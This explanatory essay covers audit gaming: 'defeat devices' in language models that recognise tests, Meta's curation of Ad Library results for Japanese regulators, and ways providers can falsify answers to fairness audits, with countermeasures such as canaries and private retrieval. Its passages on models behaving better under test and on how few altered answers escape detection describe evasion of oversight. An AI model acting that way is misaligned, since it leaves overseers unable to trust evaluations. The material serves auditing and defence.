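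In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) argues that training language models can have the same effect. He proposes three conditions for a defeat device. Some feature of the input must be more or less common in tests than in real use. The model must behave differently depending on that feature, without the model or its operator disclosing this. Its average score on the test's stated criterion must also be higher in tests than in real use. Volkswagen's cars meet this definition, but because it doesn't require intent, so could a model whose developer never meant to build a defeat device.

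Ferrara suggests several ways a model could acquire such behaviour. Its training text includes much about tests, monitoring and deception. Human graders then reward answers that look good to them, and developers keep building on the models that score well. A model could therefore learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and researchers have found that some leading models recognise them with accuracy well above chance.

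How often this leads to a true defeat device is less clear. Ferrara classifies 19 of 30 documented cases as acquired rather than engineered, but he chose the cases to illustrate different types, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common each is. In one of the best-known experiments, the researchers told the model in its instructions how its training worked, and its behaviour varied considerably with the wording. Critics can reasonably say the experimenters created part of the effect. Ferrara acknowledges this and treats natural emergence as a working assumption.

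The Volkswagen analogy is strongest on how much a passed test shows. If a model can identify a safety test and behaves better during it, whether or not anyone intended the difference, a hundred passes may be no better evidence of how it behaves elsewhere than one.

The analogy is weaker for finding the cause and fixing it. Investigators at Volkswagen could look for emails, meetings and deliberately written code. Test recognition that a model picks up in training leaves no such trail and may be spread across billions of weights. Ferrara considers locating the mechanism in a large model an open problem. A developer asked about a suspicious gap may honestly not know the cause.

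Road testing is also harder to copy for language models. Nitrogen oxides can be measured the same way on any road, and Volkswagen's software relied on a few cues that disappeared outside the laboratory. A language model's test arrives as text, and any detail of that text could reveal that it is a test. People also use models for everything from homework to programming, so no single set of tasks represents real use, although developers can get closer to it by replaying past conversations.

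Ferrara proposes keeping the task the same and varying one kind of possible cue at a time, such as the format of the question, the apparent identity of the user or signs of monitoring. If the model's behaviour changed a lot under only one kind of variation, that would suggest which cue it was responding to. This is like turning the steering wheel while the car is on the rollers. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but Ferrara has not yet tested it, and it would miss any cue that the auditor hadn't thought to vary.

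Models that learn to recognize tests also raise a problem of liability. Under a rule like the English court's, a developer could escape responsibility for a model that behaves well only when tested, because nobody planned that behavior. A rule based on the difference between behavior in tests and in production would cover that model too, but applying it would require a reliable way to measure how the model behaves in production.

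## Meta's Ad Library and the Japanese regulators

Japanese regulators who wanted to know how Meta handled scam ads could look at the real ads. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a free public database called the Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. So the regulators were checking the platforms in everyday use, rather than in a laboratory test like the one Volkswagen's cars detected. But Meta could see what people searched for, and its staff removed scam ads from the results.

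### Searching like a regulator

In 2024, a flood of obvious scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake investment schemes and AI-generated celebrity endorsements, upset Japanese regulators. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff expected verification to reduce fraud, but estimated that doing it everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%. These details come from internal documents described in a December 2025 Reuters investigation, which Interaksyon republished as *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

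According to one document, the regulators used searches of the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well Meta tackled scams. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users used most often to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months, a memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in the latest week and none in the last four days. The memo also cited an interview in which a prominent legislator from the ruling party said fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, although the clean search results may not have been the reason.

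Staff said their goal was to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams and make problem ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. For each country, staff built a long list of keywords that regulators might use. The playbook also covered ways to delay regulation, such as announcing a voluntary verification scheme a year before an expected law and then asking for time to let it work.

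Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which removed scams it had already blocked from the default results. Its systems rechecked every ad that appeared in a new search. Managers had proposed removing keyword search altogether, but Meta decided against this because it feared the regulators' reaction.

### Fewer in the library, fewer overall

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that any of this was misleading. He said Meta had deleted the scam ads from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library, so users could no longer fall for them. Staff check the library regularly, he said, because fewer scam ads there means fewer on the platform, and user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Meta also disputes Reuters' reading of the playbook, according to Blaze Media's *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation*.

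Much of this reply is right. Regulators want Meta to delete scams, the words people use to find them are a sensible place to start, and each deletion reduces the total. But the total may fall much less than the search results suggest.

In an invented example, a country has 10,000 scam ads, of which 500 appear under the regulators' keywords. Meta deletes 450 of the 500 and none of the others. The number that regulators can find falls by 90%, from 500 to 50, while the total falls by only 4.5%, from 10,000 to 9,550. Stone's claim that fewer ads in the library means fewer on the platform holds in this example, but a regulator who assumed the total had also fallen by 90% would overestimate the improvement twentyfold.

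More generally, let *s* be the share of scam ads that match the keywords, *a* the fraction of matching ads that Meta deletes, and *b* the fraction of other scam ads that it deletes. The number of scam ads that a keyword search finds falls by the fraction *a*, while the total number falls by the fraction *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. If some scams don't match the keywords, these fractions are equal only when *a* = *b*. Search results were never a random sample of scam ads, but they could have tracked the trend if Meta had deleted matching and non-matching ads at the same rate. They stopped being a fair guide once staff used the regulators' keywords to decide which ads to delete.

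The example may understate how much Meta's deletions helped, because it counts ads rather than views. If the 500 matching ads received 40% of all views of scam ads, split evenly among them, deleting 450 would cut those views by 36%. Such a large share is plausible if scammers spend the most on ads showing the most famous faces. But the zero in Meta's memo can't show whether views fell that much, because it reflects only what the searches found.

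Uber's Greyball tool was a purer case of selective display. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that Uber had identified officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The app showed these officials fake cars or no cars at all, while other people nearby saw the real ones. An official could have seen the real cars by borrowing a stranger's phone. The ads deleted from the Ad Library were gone for everyone, so the Japanese regulators needed to hide what they were searching for rather than their identity.

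### What the police counted

Police statistics offer a check on Meta's reply that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of keywords. Japan's police count investment frauds linked to social media and record how the victims first came into contact with the fraudsters. The figures below come from The Japan Times (2024) and two articles by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026) and *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務相「自主的な改善を促す」 大手4社は削除実績の開示が不十分* (2026). The approximate numbers follow from published totals and percentages.

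| Period | Investment frauds linked to social media | Of these, began with an ad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2024 | 3,570 | about 1,840 |
| July–December 2024 | about 2,840 | about 1,060 |
| January–June 2025 | 2,873 | about 880 |
| July–December 2025 | 6,650 | about 2,910 |
| January–June 2026 | 5,893 | 2,330 |

Frauds that began with an ad fell by about half between early 2024 and early 2025. This supports Meta's claim that it removed real scams, although in June 2024 the government had also asked all the large platforms to tighten their checks. But 880 frauds in six months is still far from the zero in the memo, and the number then more than tripled.

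Part of the increase may have been fraud that moved to a rival's platform. Frauds that began with an ad on YouTube, which Google owns, rose from 49 in 2024 to 1,024 in 2025. Those that began with an ad anywhere else fell slightly, from 2,852 to 2,761. In November 2026, Japan's communications ministry warned that stronger measures by one company could move the harm to another's service, according to 日本時事新聞. It is also unclear whether the improvement on Meta's own platforms lasted. Instagram ads led to 567 frauds in the first half of 2026, compared with 617 in the whole of 2025.

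These figures are incomplete and can lag, because some victims never go to the police and others may do so months after they saw the ad. That makes them too slow for judging last week's ads, but a regulator could have used them to question a sudden drop to zero in the number of scam ads found.

### Taiwan's verification rule

Taiwan introduced the rule that Meta had feared in Japan. A 2023 law ordered platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's response, and in 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers. They told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

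Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of ads impersonating someone by 94% within a year. Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam over a longer period, during which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and a website where citizens could report them. Verification therefore probably accounts for only part of the 96% drop.

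Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta's system couldn't show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, it showed them more often in the other countries. The revenue moved with the ads, and so did the harm, according to a document from March 2025. Regulators in Taiwan could have measured fraud at home correctly and still overestimated how much their rule prevented, just as someone watching a polling station in Russia where the count was honest would have missed extra votes at a neighboring one. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly move scams to other countries unless the company enforced it worldwide.

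Meta (2026) said in March 2026 that it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Because the target is a share of revenue rather than of advertisers, Meta could reach it while leaving many small accounts unverified, and an account can run a scam without spending much.

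### Lawsuits and a European finding

In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit, sued Meta for allegedly misleading users about scams. Its complaint describes the Japanese clean-up, according to *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026). Meta says the allegations misrepresent its work. The day before the suit, Wired searched the Ad Library and still found several active ads for "secret" tax cheques that led to a site promising an investment strategy, according to Știrile ProTV's *Meta, acuzată că promovează reclame dubioase și înșelătorii online*. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam ads in May, and Rhode Island did so in October.

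Japanese courts sided with Meta in two suits, both about fake celebrity ads rather than the searches. In October a Yokohama court dismissed a claim for damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Yokohama court dismisses suit against Meta over fake ads* (2026). In November a Tokyo court rejected a claim by the businessman Yusaku Maezawa, whose likeness scammers had used.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, Meta had identified scam ads as a risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged across its first four annual risk reports. Meta rejects the finding and can still contest it. If the final decision goes against Meta, it could be fined up to 6% of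 its worldwide annual turnover.

### Samples that Meta can't predict

A regulator could change the keywords for every check and keep them secret. But Meta runs the library, so it can see each keyword once someone searches for it. The regulator should therefore save the results of the first search, because a repeat may look cleaner. Even the first results could make Meta's ads look cleaner than they are if its systems recheck the ads before displaying them. Cryptographic methods can hide some audit questions from the party that answers them, but the regulator would still see only the ads that matched its keywords.

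A random sample of all ads avoids this problem. Suppose the 10,000 scam ads in the invented example are among 200,000 ads running in the country. In a random sample of 2,000, the regulator would expect to find about 100 scams before the clean-up and 96 after it. Chance alone could easily move either number by 10 or 20, so the regulator would rightly see no clear improvement. If Meta had deleted 90% of the scam ads, the sample would contain only about 10. Sampling views instead of ads would be better still, because an ad shown to a million people would count for more than one shown to a hundred.

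The regulator needs legal access to Meta's data to draw a random sample of all the ads it shows, because a keyword search can't produce one. The data should include deleted ads, the dates each ad ran and how many people saw it. Meta could still leave ads out, by accident or on purpose. The regulator could check for this by collecting ads from volunteers' phones and looking each one up in Meta's database. Each lookup is a canary query, an audit question whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. If many of the volunteers' ads are missing, the regulator shouldn't trust a sample drawn from that database.

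Developers of language models can log an auditor's questions just as Meta could log searches. If a developer corrects the answers to those questions and little else, then by the same arithmetic the auditor may find 90% fewer failures while the number in production barely changes.

### Figures that companies report about themselves

Regulators also depend on numbers that companies calculate themselves. Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026). Neither number measures how many scam ads people saw. Removals can rise because Meta got better at catching scams or because scammers posted more of them. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it excludes scam ads Meta never caught.

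The 50% fall that Stone cited in December 2025 was in user reports of scams over the past year. A month earlier, Meta had told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 2025, according to Social Media Today's *Meta sued by Consumer Federation of America*. Both figures could be accurate, since their wording and dates differ. But people also send fewer reports if reporting is difficult or seems pointless, and the Commission's preliminary view is that Meta didn't give users adequate tools for reporting. The meaning of "verified" can vary too. When Meta considered voluntarily verifying all advertisers in 2024, it wrote in a strategy document that it could "set our own definitions of verification".

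Burnat and Davidson's *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates how a company could exploit such freedom under laws that require regular reports, including the EU's AI Act. Over twelve rounds, the simulated company reports a score between 0 and 1 and the number of cases, *n*, behind it. In some rounds an auditor learns the true score. The auditor objects if the reported score *p* differs from it by more than 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), a margin meant to allow for chance. At a reported score of 0.5, the margin is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100, so the auditor would object to an exaggeration of 0.05 only in the larger sample.

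The simulated auditors followed five rules, such as checking every third round or checking more often after a suspicious result. One company exaggerated its score by 0.05 every time, as a company might by always using the most flattering definition, and all the auditors caught it at their first audit. A company that reported its score two rounds late lasted longer, about three times as long when audits came every third round. Late reports didn't flatter the company on average, because the true score moved up and down at random. Burnat and Davidson point out that late reports would flatter a company whose system was steadily getting worse.

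When the company cut its sample from 1,000 cases to 100, the auditor caught it only under a rule that required at least 500 cases. When the company reported honestly in the rounds it expected the auditor to check and exaggerated in all the others, the auditor did not catch it under any rule.

In these simulations the company knew the planned audit dates in advance. Burnat and Davidson expect that drawing the dates privately would help, but they didn't test it. If an auditor secretly picks four of the twelve rounds at random, a company that exaggerates in eight of them has only a 1 in 495 chance of avoiding every audit. But a company that exaggerates in just one important round has a two in three chance of avoiding an audit in that round. Real companies may also find tactics that the simulations leave out.

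Japan has begun to set some of the definitions that companies had chosen for themselves. In its July review of digital advertising, *デジタル広告の流通を巡る諸課題への対応に関するモニタリング（令和７年度）総括* (2026), the communications ministry wrote that Google, Meta, TikTok and X had not given adequate answers about the ads they removed. It wanted the number of requests, the number of removals and the time taken, broken down by type of ad rather than combined. In August seven government bodies asked five companies, including Meta, for specific details, such as the share of removal requests they carried out and their reasons for refusing the rest.

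The request is non-binding official guidance, as 日本時事新聞 points out. It asks for figures covering 1 October 2026 to 28 February 2027, and the companies have known these dates since August. A company could make a special effort for those five months and relax in March, so its report is worth comparing with the police figures for the spring.

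## Fairness audits of a model that can be questioned but not inspected

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan, and a regulator wants to know whether the model treats men and women alike. The regulator has only black-box access, which means it sends loan applications through a query interface the bank set up for the audit and gets a yes or no for each. The bank can see every application the regulator sends, as Meta could see every search of its Ad Library.

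The bank can give an auditor answers that the model didn't produce, and it knows when an auditor is asking. Regulators currently have to notify companies before an audit, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that even without notice, a company can identify auditors by their use of a special research interface, by a network address that it has exempted from its blocks on automated access, or by unusual query patterns.

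### Twenty changed answers

The regulator sends an audit set of 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. The model approves 120 of the men (60%) and 90 of the women (45%). The difference between the two approval rates, here 15 percentage points, is the demographic parity gap. The regulator tolerates a gap of up to 5 points, so an honest bank would fail the audit by 10 points.

A dishonest bank can change a few answers before it sends them. Each time it changes a woman's rejection to an approval, the approval rate for women rises by 1/200, or half a percentage point. Twenty changes bring the rate to 55% and the gap down to the permitted 5 points.

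There is no cheaper way to do it, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove. One changed answer affects the approval rate of only one group, and moves it by 1 divided by the size of that group. So no single change can narrow the gap by more than 1/*n*_min, where *n*_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. To bring a gap *d* down to the tolerance *ε*, the bank must therefore change at least

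*m* = (|*d*| − *ε*) × *n*_min

answers, rounded up. An excess of 0.10 takes 0.10 × 200 = 20 changes, and an excess of 0.01 takes just 2.

An unbalanced audit set makes cheating easier. If the 400 applications came from 360 men and 40 women, changing the answer on one woman's application would move the women's rate by 2.5 points, so 4 changes would hide the same 10 points.

Equal approval rates are only one idea of fairness, and a crude one, because they ignore whether applicants would have repaid. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that this also makes them the easiest measure to manipulate, because the measure depends only on the model's answers, not on whether they are right. Godinot and colleagues extend their analysis to equal opportunity, which in this example would compare approval rates only among people who would repay. These groups are smaller, so hiding an excess of the same size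 takes even fewer changes.

### Questions with known answers

The regulator can include canary queries, whose true answers it already knows. For example, it could find volunteers who have applied to the bank as ordinary customers and put their applications into the audit set. If the bank's answer in the audit differs from the one it gave the customer, something is wrong.

Let *n* be the number of queries, *m* the number of altered answers and *k* the number of canaries. Let *q* be the probability that the bank can't tell a given canary from the other queries. Then the bank alters the answer to any one canary with probability *qm*/*n*, and the chance that at least one canary exposes it is

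1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

With 400 queries, 20 altered answers, 5 canaries and *q* = 0.8, each canary has a 4% chance of exposing the bank, and the five together have a chance of about 18%. Fifty canaries would raise this to 87%. If the bank needs to alter only 2 answers, the chance with five canaries falls to 2%.

The formula assumes that the altered answers are spread randomly over the audit set, but a regulator may be able to guess where they are. In the example, the bank approved 20 of the 110 women whom its model had rejected. If all five canaries were women from that group, the chance of catching the bank would be 54%. However, a bank that expected this could instead reject 20 men whom its model had approved, so the regulator would need canaries from both groups.

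The source of the known answers also matters. Godinot and colleagues suggest either paying people to label the queries or putting the same queries to the company's public service. A panel of experts can say what the bank should have decided, but honest models make mistakes, so a disagreement with the panel proves little. The regulator needs the answer that an ordinary customer got. For loans, that usually requires a real person with a real application, so the regulator is likely to have five canaries rather than fifty.

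### Hiding which answers the regulator reads

Godinot and colleagues propose making the bank answer many more questions than the regulator will read, without telling it which ones those are. Their method uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading an entry in a database without its owner finding out which entry it was. It works like this:

1. The regulator and the bank agree on a large candidate set of applications, say 2,000.
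2. The bank runs its model on all of them and arranges the answers in a table.
3. The bank sends the regulator a digest, a short code calculated from the table. The regulator can't work out the answers from the digest, but it can later detect whether the bank has switched to a different table.
4. The regulator secretly picks 400 applications at random. To read one answer, it writes a list of numbers, one for each column of the table, with a 1 for the column it wants and a 0 for all the others. It encrypts every number and sends the list to the bank.
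5. The bank multiplies its table by the encrypted list, which this kind of encryption allows it to do without decrypting anything. The columns multiplied by 0 drop out. The result contains only the column that the regulator wanted, but it is still encrypted, so the bank can't tell which column that was.
6. The regulator decrypts the result, finds the answer it was looking for and checks that it came from the table the bank committed to.

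For example, a table might hold four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, each in its own column. To read the third, the regulator sends encrypted versions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The bank calculates (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) and returns an encrypted 1. Because the bank used every answer in the table, it can't tell from the calculation which one the regulator read.

Reading one answer took about a millisecond from a table of 128 kibibytes, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds from a table of 8 gibibytes. The bank reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit, because the regulator still reads only 400 answers. A more thorough solution is to run the model directly on encrypted applications, so that the bank never sees the questions, but this is much slower and often requires changes to the model.

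### What the main theorem proves

The bank no longer knows which answers to change, so it has to change some across the whole candidate set. How many? Let *N*_min be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, and let *d* now be the gap there. The main theorem states that the bank will pass with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* if it changes

(|*d*| − *ε* + *γ*) × *N*_min

answers, where *γ* = √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*_min). The term *γ* is a margin for sampling error. The 400 answers that the regulator reads could show a bigger gap than the full 2,000, so a cautious bank will aim for a gap somewhat below the tolerance.

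This number of changes is enough for the bank to pass, but it might also pass with fewer. The claim in the paper's abstract that a provider hiding unfairness "must falsify a significantly larger number of responses" is therefore stronger than what the theorem establishes. The earlier formula for an ordinary audit gives a true minimum, so comparing the two numbers directly makes hiding the audit set look more effective than the proof supports.

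Without the margin for sampling error, the two formulas differ only in the size of the group. If the 2,000 candidates include 1,000 women, hiding an excess of 10 points takes 100 changes rather than 20. But there are also five times as many answers, so the bank still alters 5% of them, and the chance that a canary catches the bank depends on that share. The risk to the bank therefore grows mainly because of the margin.

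In this example, a 95% chance of passing requires a margin of 21 points, but the tolerance is only 5. The bank would have to reduce the gap to minus 16 points, which is impossible because a gap can't be negative. The best it can do is bring the gap roughly to zero. That takes 150 changes, or 7.5% of the answers, and five canaries would then catch it 27% of the time instead of 18%.

Hiding the audit set has another benefit that these detection rates don't include: it makes passing less certain. In an ordinary audit, 20 changes guarantee a pass. If the bank alters the same 5% of the candidate set, the gap there will be exactly 5 points, and a random sample of 400 will stay within the tolerance only about half the time. If the bank closes the gap completely, it will pass about three times in four. Its chance of both passing and escaping five canaries therefore falls from 82% in the ordinary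 audit to roughly 55%. But the same sampling error would fail a perfectly fair bank about one time in four, so a regulator with a tolerance this tight should read more than 400 answers.

### Credit, rearrest and hate speech

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card customers who might default, defendants in Florida who might be rearrested (COMPAS), and Twitter posts that might be hate speech (HateDay). In each case they set the tolerance at half the model's real gap, so the provider had to hide the other half. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set, and the provider wanted an 80% chance of passing. The last two columns give the chance of catching the provider with 50 canaries.

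| Data and groups compared | Gap, in points | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden audit set | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden audit set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 4.4 | 27 of 6,750 | 107 of 13,500 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, age | 2.7 | 34 of 6,750 | 134 of 13,500 | 18% | 33% |
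| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set nearly doubles the chance of detection in most rows, but much of this increase comes from the choice of tolerance. In all seven rows, the theorem's margin for sampling error is larger than the tolerance, so the provider can't reach the theorem's target. Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider then closes the whole gap as a best effort. In the ordinary audit, the provider has to close only half the gap, so hiding the audit set doubles the share of altered answers. If the tolerance had been a tenth of the gap, hiding the audit set would have increased that share by only about a ninth. The detection rates also come from the canary formula, not from simulated audits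 with real canaries.

The HateDay result is very weak. The smaller language group makes up only 8% of the posts, and the provider can pass by changing just 7 of 18,225 answers. Those changes hide only 0.4 points, which may not matter much, but small groups are a problem even when the hidden gap is large. In the audit with 360 men and 40 women, where changing 4 answers hid 10 points of the gap, five canaries would catch the bank only 4% of the time. Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing an audit set in which the groups are more balanced, which requires a candidate set with enough people from the smaller group.

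### What the auditor expects to see

A regulator without canaries still has some idea of how a competent lending model would answer, perhaps from public loan data or from trying similar models. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this the auditor's prior, and define it as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to find. The regulator can then check whether the answers are fair and whether a model in that set could have produced them. If none could, the bank has probably tampered with the answers.

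Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this second check is useless if the bank knows everything the regulator expects. An audit makes sense only if at least one of the expected models is fair, since otherwise the regulator could condemn the bank without asking anything. A bank that knows all the expected models can find a fair one and give that model's answers. The bank will then appear both fair and honest, however many questions the regulator asks. A regulator who relies on a well-known public dataset therefore gives the bank the means to deceive it.

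Private knowledge helps the regulator because the bank has to guess what would look suspicious. Suppose the regulator has its own confidential records of 400 past loans and knows who repaid. It sends those applications to the bank and counts the mistakes. The bank's real model was trained to be accurate, so any answers the bank alters to look fair will tend to be less accurate. If the regulator finds many more mistakes than good models usually make, it has grounds for suspicion. The bank doesn't have the records, so its best response is to change as few answers as it can.

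How much a company can conceal depends on the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of models that predicted employment from US census data or recognised features in photos of celebrities, and found that a company could often conceal a gap of 10 to 20 points. When they increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples, the gap a company could conceal fell to zero in only one of the four cases they show, recognising whether a celebrity was smiling. That task is easy, so good models make few mistakes and altered answers stand out.

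Lending is probably more like the other three. The credit models in the tests by Godinot and colleagues were right about 82% of the time, so they would make around 72 mistakes in 400 answers. If the bank alters 20 borderline cases, it might correct about as many mistakes as it adds, and the total would barely change. The check can't work at all if the regulator's own records show no gap between the groups, because the regulator should then expect fair answers and has no reason to doubt them.

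### Comparing two imperfect sources

A regulator could also compare the audit interface with what ordinary users see. Researchers who did this with TikTok during the 2024 European elections found significant discrepancies between its official research interface and its public one, according to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023). Such discrepancies can be innocent, but nobody would have noticed them from the research interface alone.

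The two sources rarely match perfectly. For example, the audit interface of a recruitment tool might have a field for gender, while its public page accepts only a CV. The auditor could guess gender from first names. A simple rule based on the last letter was right 94.2% of the time with French names. Wrong guesses will cause some mismatches even if the company is honest, so the auditor should accuse it only if there are clearly more mismatches than the guessing would produce.

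In a simulation with census data on income, an auditor who cross-checked 127 of 750 queries in this way had a 70% chance of detecting a manipulation just large enough to make the model pass the fairness test. With around 340 cross-checks, detection was practically certain. But the auditor has to estimate the rate of innocent mismatches independently. If the company supplies that estimate, it can claim a rate high enough to hide its altered answers from the comparison.

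### Samples and explanations that the bank chooses

The bank might offer a sample of its past decisions as evidence instead of answering questions. Le Merrer and Tredan describe an earlier result by Fukuchi and colleagues, who showed that a company can pick a sample that looks fair and representative, even to an auditor who knows what the full data look like.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such selection can make a model appear fairer. The researchers measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of favourable decisions by the higher group's. A common rule in the United States treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. They looked for the fairest-looking sample that would pass seven statistical tests of whether it was representative. For one income dataset, the true ratio was 0.67, but samples that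 passed every test reached 0.95 with 10% of the records and 0.84 with 20%. For another dataset, with a true ratio of 0.30, the highest ratios were 0.54 with 10% and 0.42 with 20%, so the deception would have failed because both were still below 0.8.

Larger samples leave less room to cheat, and Lafargue and colleagues consider sample size the most effective defence in practice. They also advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely. A regulator with access to all the records could calculate the ratio directly.

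Explanations can mislead in a similar way. A bank could publish a short list of rules about income and debt that matches most of its model's decisions but leaves out the discrimination. An applicant whom the model rejected because of her gender might then read that her income was too low. Le Merrer and Tredan cite several results showing that companies can manipulate explanations in ways that an auditor with no other evidence cannot detect.

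### When the audited model is the real one

Canaries and second sources can only reveal a difference between a model's answers in the audit and in everyday use. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. A company can therefore choose the model that suits it.

Chou and colleagues distinguish two methods, hard and soft manipulation. In hard manipulation, someone edits the numbers inside a trained model. On four datasets, including COMPAS and two about credit, they could reverse the decision for any individual they scored except one, while keeping the model's overall error within 1% of the original. A bank could use this to reject one particular applicant without changing anyone else's decision. In soft manipulation, someone trains many plausible models and keeps the one with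 the most convenient results. This has smaller effects but is much harder to prove, because no one has edited anything.

Both would pass a black-box audit, because the chosen model gives the same answers to everyone who asks. If the auditor also gets the training data and code, it can rebuild the original model and find the edits. The auditor would still miss soft manipulation, because the code does produce the chosen model. It can expose soft manipulation only if the company registers in advance how it will search for a model. These conclusions assume that the company does not lie outright in its documents.

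A bank could use the same freedom to look for a model with a small gap on the 2,000 agreed applications and a larger gap on other applications. If the bank then used that model for real customers, it would be gaming the audit rather than staging it, and the remedy would be a more representative candidate set, not more canaries.

### From yes or no to language models

Many companies use language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as which comments to remove or which job applicants to interview. The arithmetic of altered answers applies unchanged to these decisions. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about auditors who collude with the provider, but it also reports the same measure, demographic parity, for a language model that classified comments as toxic or not. The gap between comments about Christians and comments about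 Muslims was 23 points. When the researchers divided the comments unevenly among 20 honest auditors, many of the auditors found a gap in the opposite direction, so an unrepresentative audit set can mislead without any manipulation.

A yes-or-no measure can miss bias altogether. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed to invest every time, so an auditor who compared only approval rates would have found no difference. Yet it gave founders from elite universities such as Harvard about €17,000 more on average than founders from less prestigious ones. Facchini doesn't claim that this premium is unfair, since a good education might predict success.

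An audit can also look at how a model ranks cases, which doesn't depend on where someone draws the line between yes and no. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for language models with few queries. Godinot and colleagues say their analysis still works for measures other than approval rates if there is a limit on how much one altered answer can change the result. Yes-or-no answers have such a limit. Sums of money have one only if the auditor sets a maximum, and with free text someone first has to turn each answer into a score.

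Another difficulty is that language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose an honest provider's model contradicts its own earlier answer 5% of the time. With 50 canaries, there is a 92% chance of at least one mismatch, so the regulator can't treat a single mismatch as proof. If it accused providers only after six or more mismatches, it would wrongly accuse an honest one less than 4% of the time. But it would catch a provider that altered 5% of its answers only about a quarter of the time, compared with 87% if the model were perfectly consistent. Asking each question many times would help, but would take many more queries.

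Models can also change between the two answers. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 a year apart and found a significantly different pattern of biases, although no single bias changed significantly under the strictest test. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the preference for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks. An old canary could therefore make an honest provider look dishonest. Asking the public service and the audit interface the same question at about the same time is safer. This is relatively easy for language models because anyone can buy access, whereas a canary for a bank requires a loan applicant.

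The hidden audit set is harder to transfer to a general-purpose chatbot, because no agreed list of questions can represent all its uses. A provider could make the chatbot behave well on the list and differently elsewhere. This is easier with large models because they have so many adjustable parameters. Le Merrer and Tredan note that such a model can stay consistent with all the answers an auditor has collected while the provider optimises its other answers for something else, such as accuracy. The method is therefore more promising for a language model with one narrow job, such as screening CVs, than for a general assistant.

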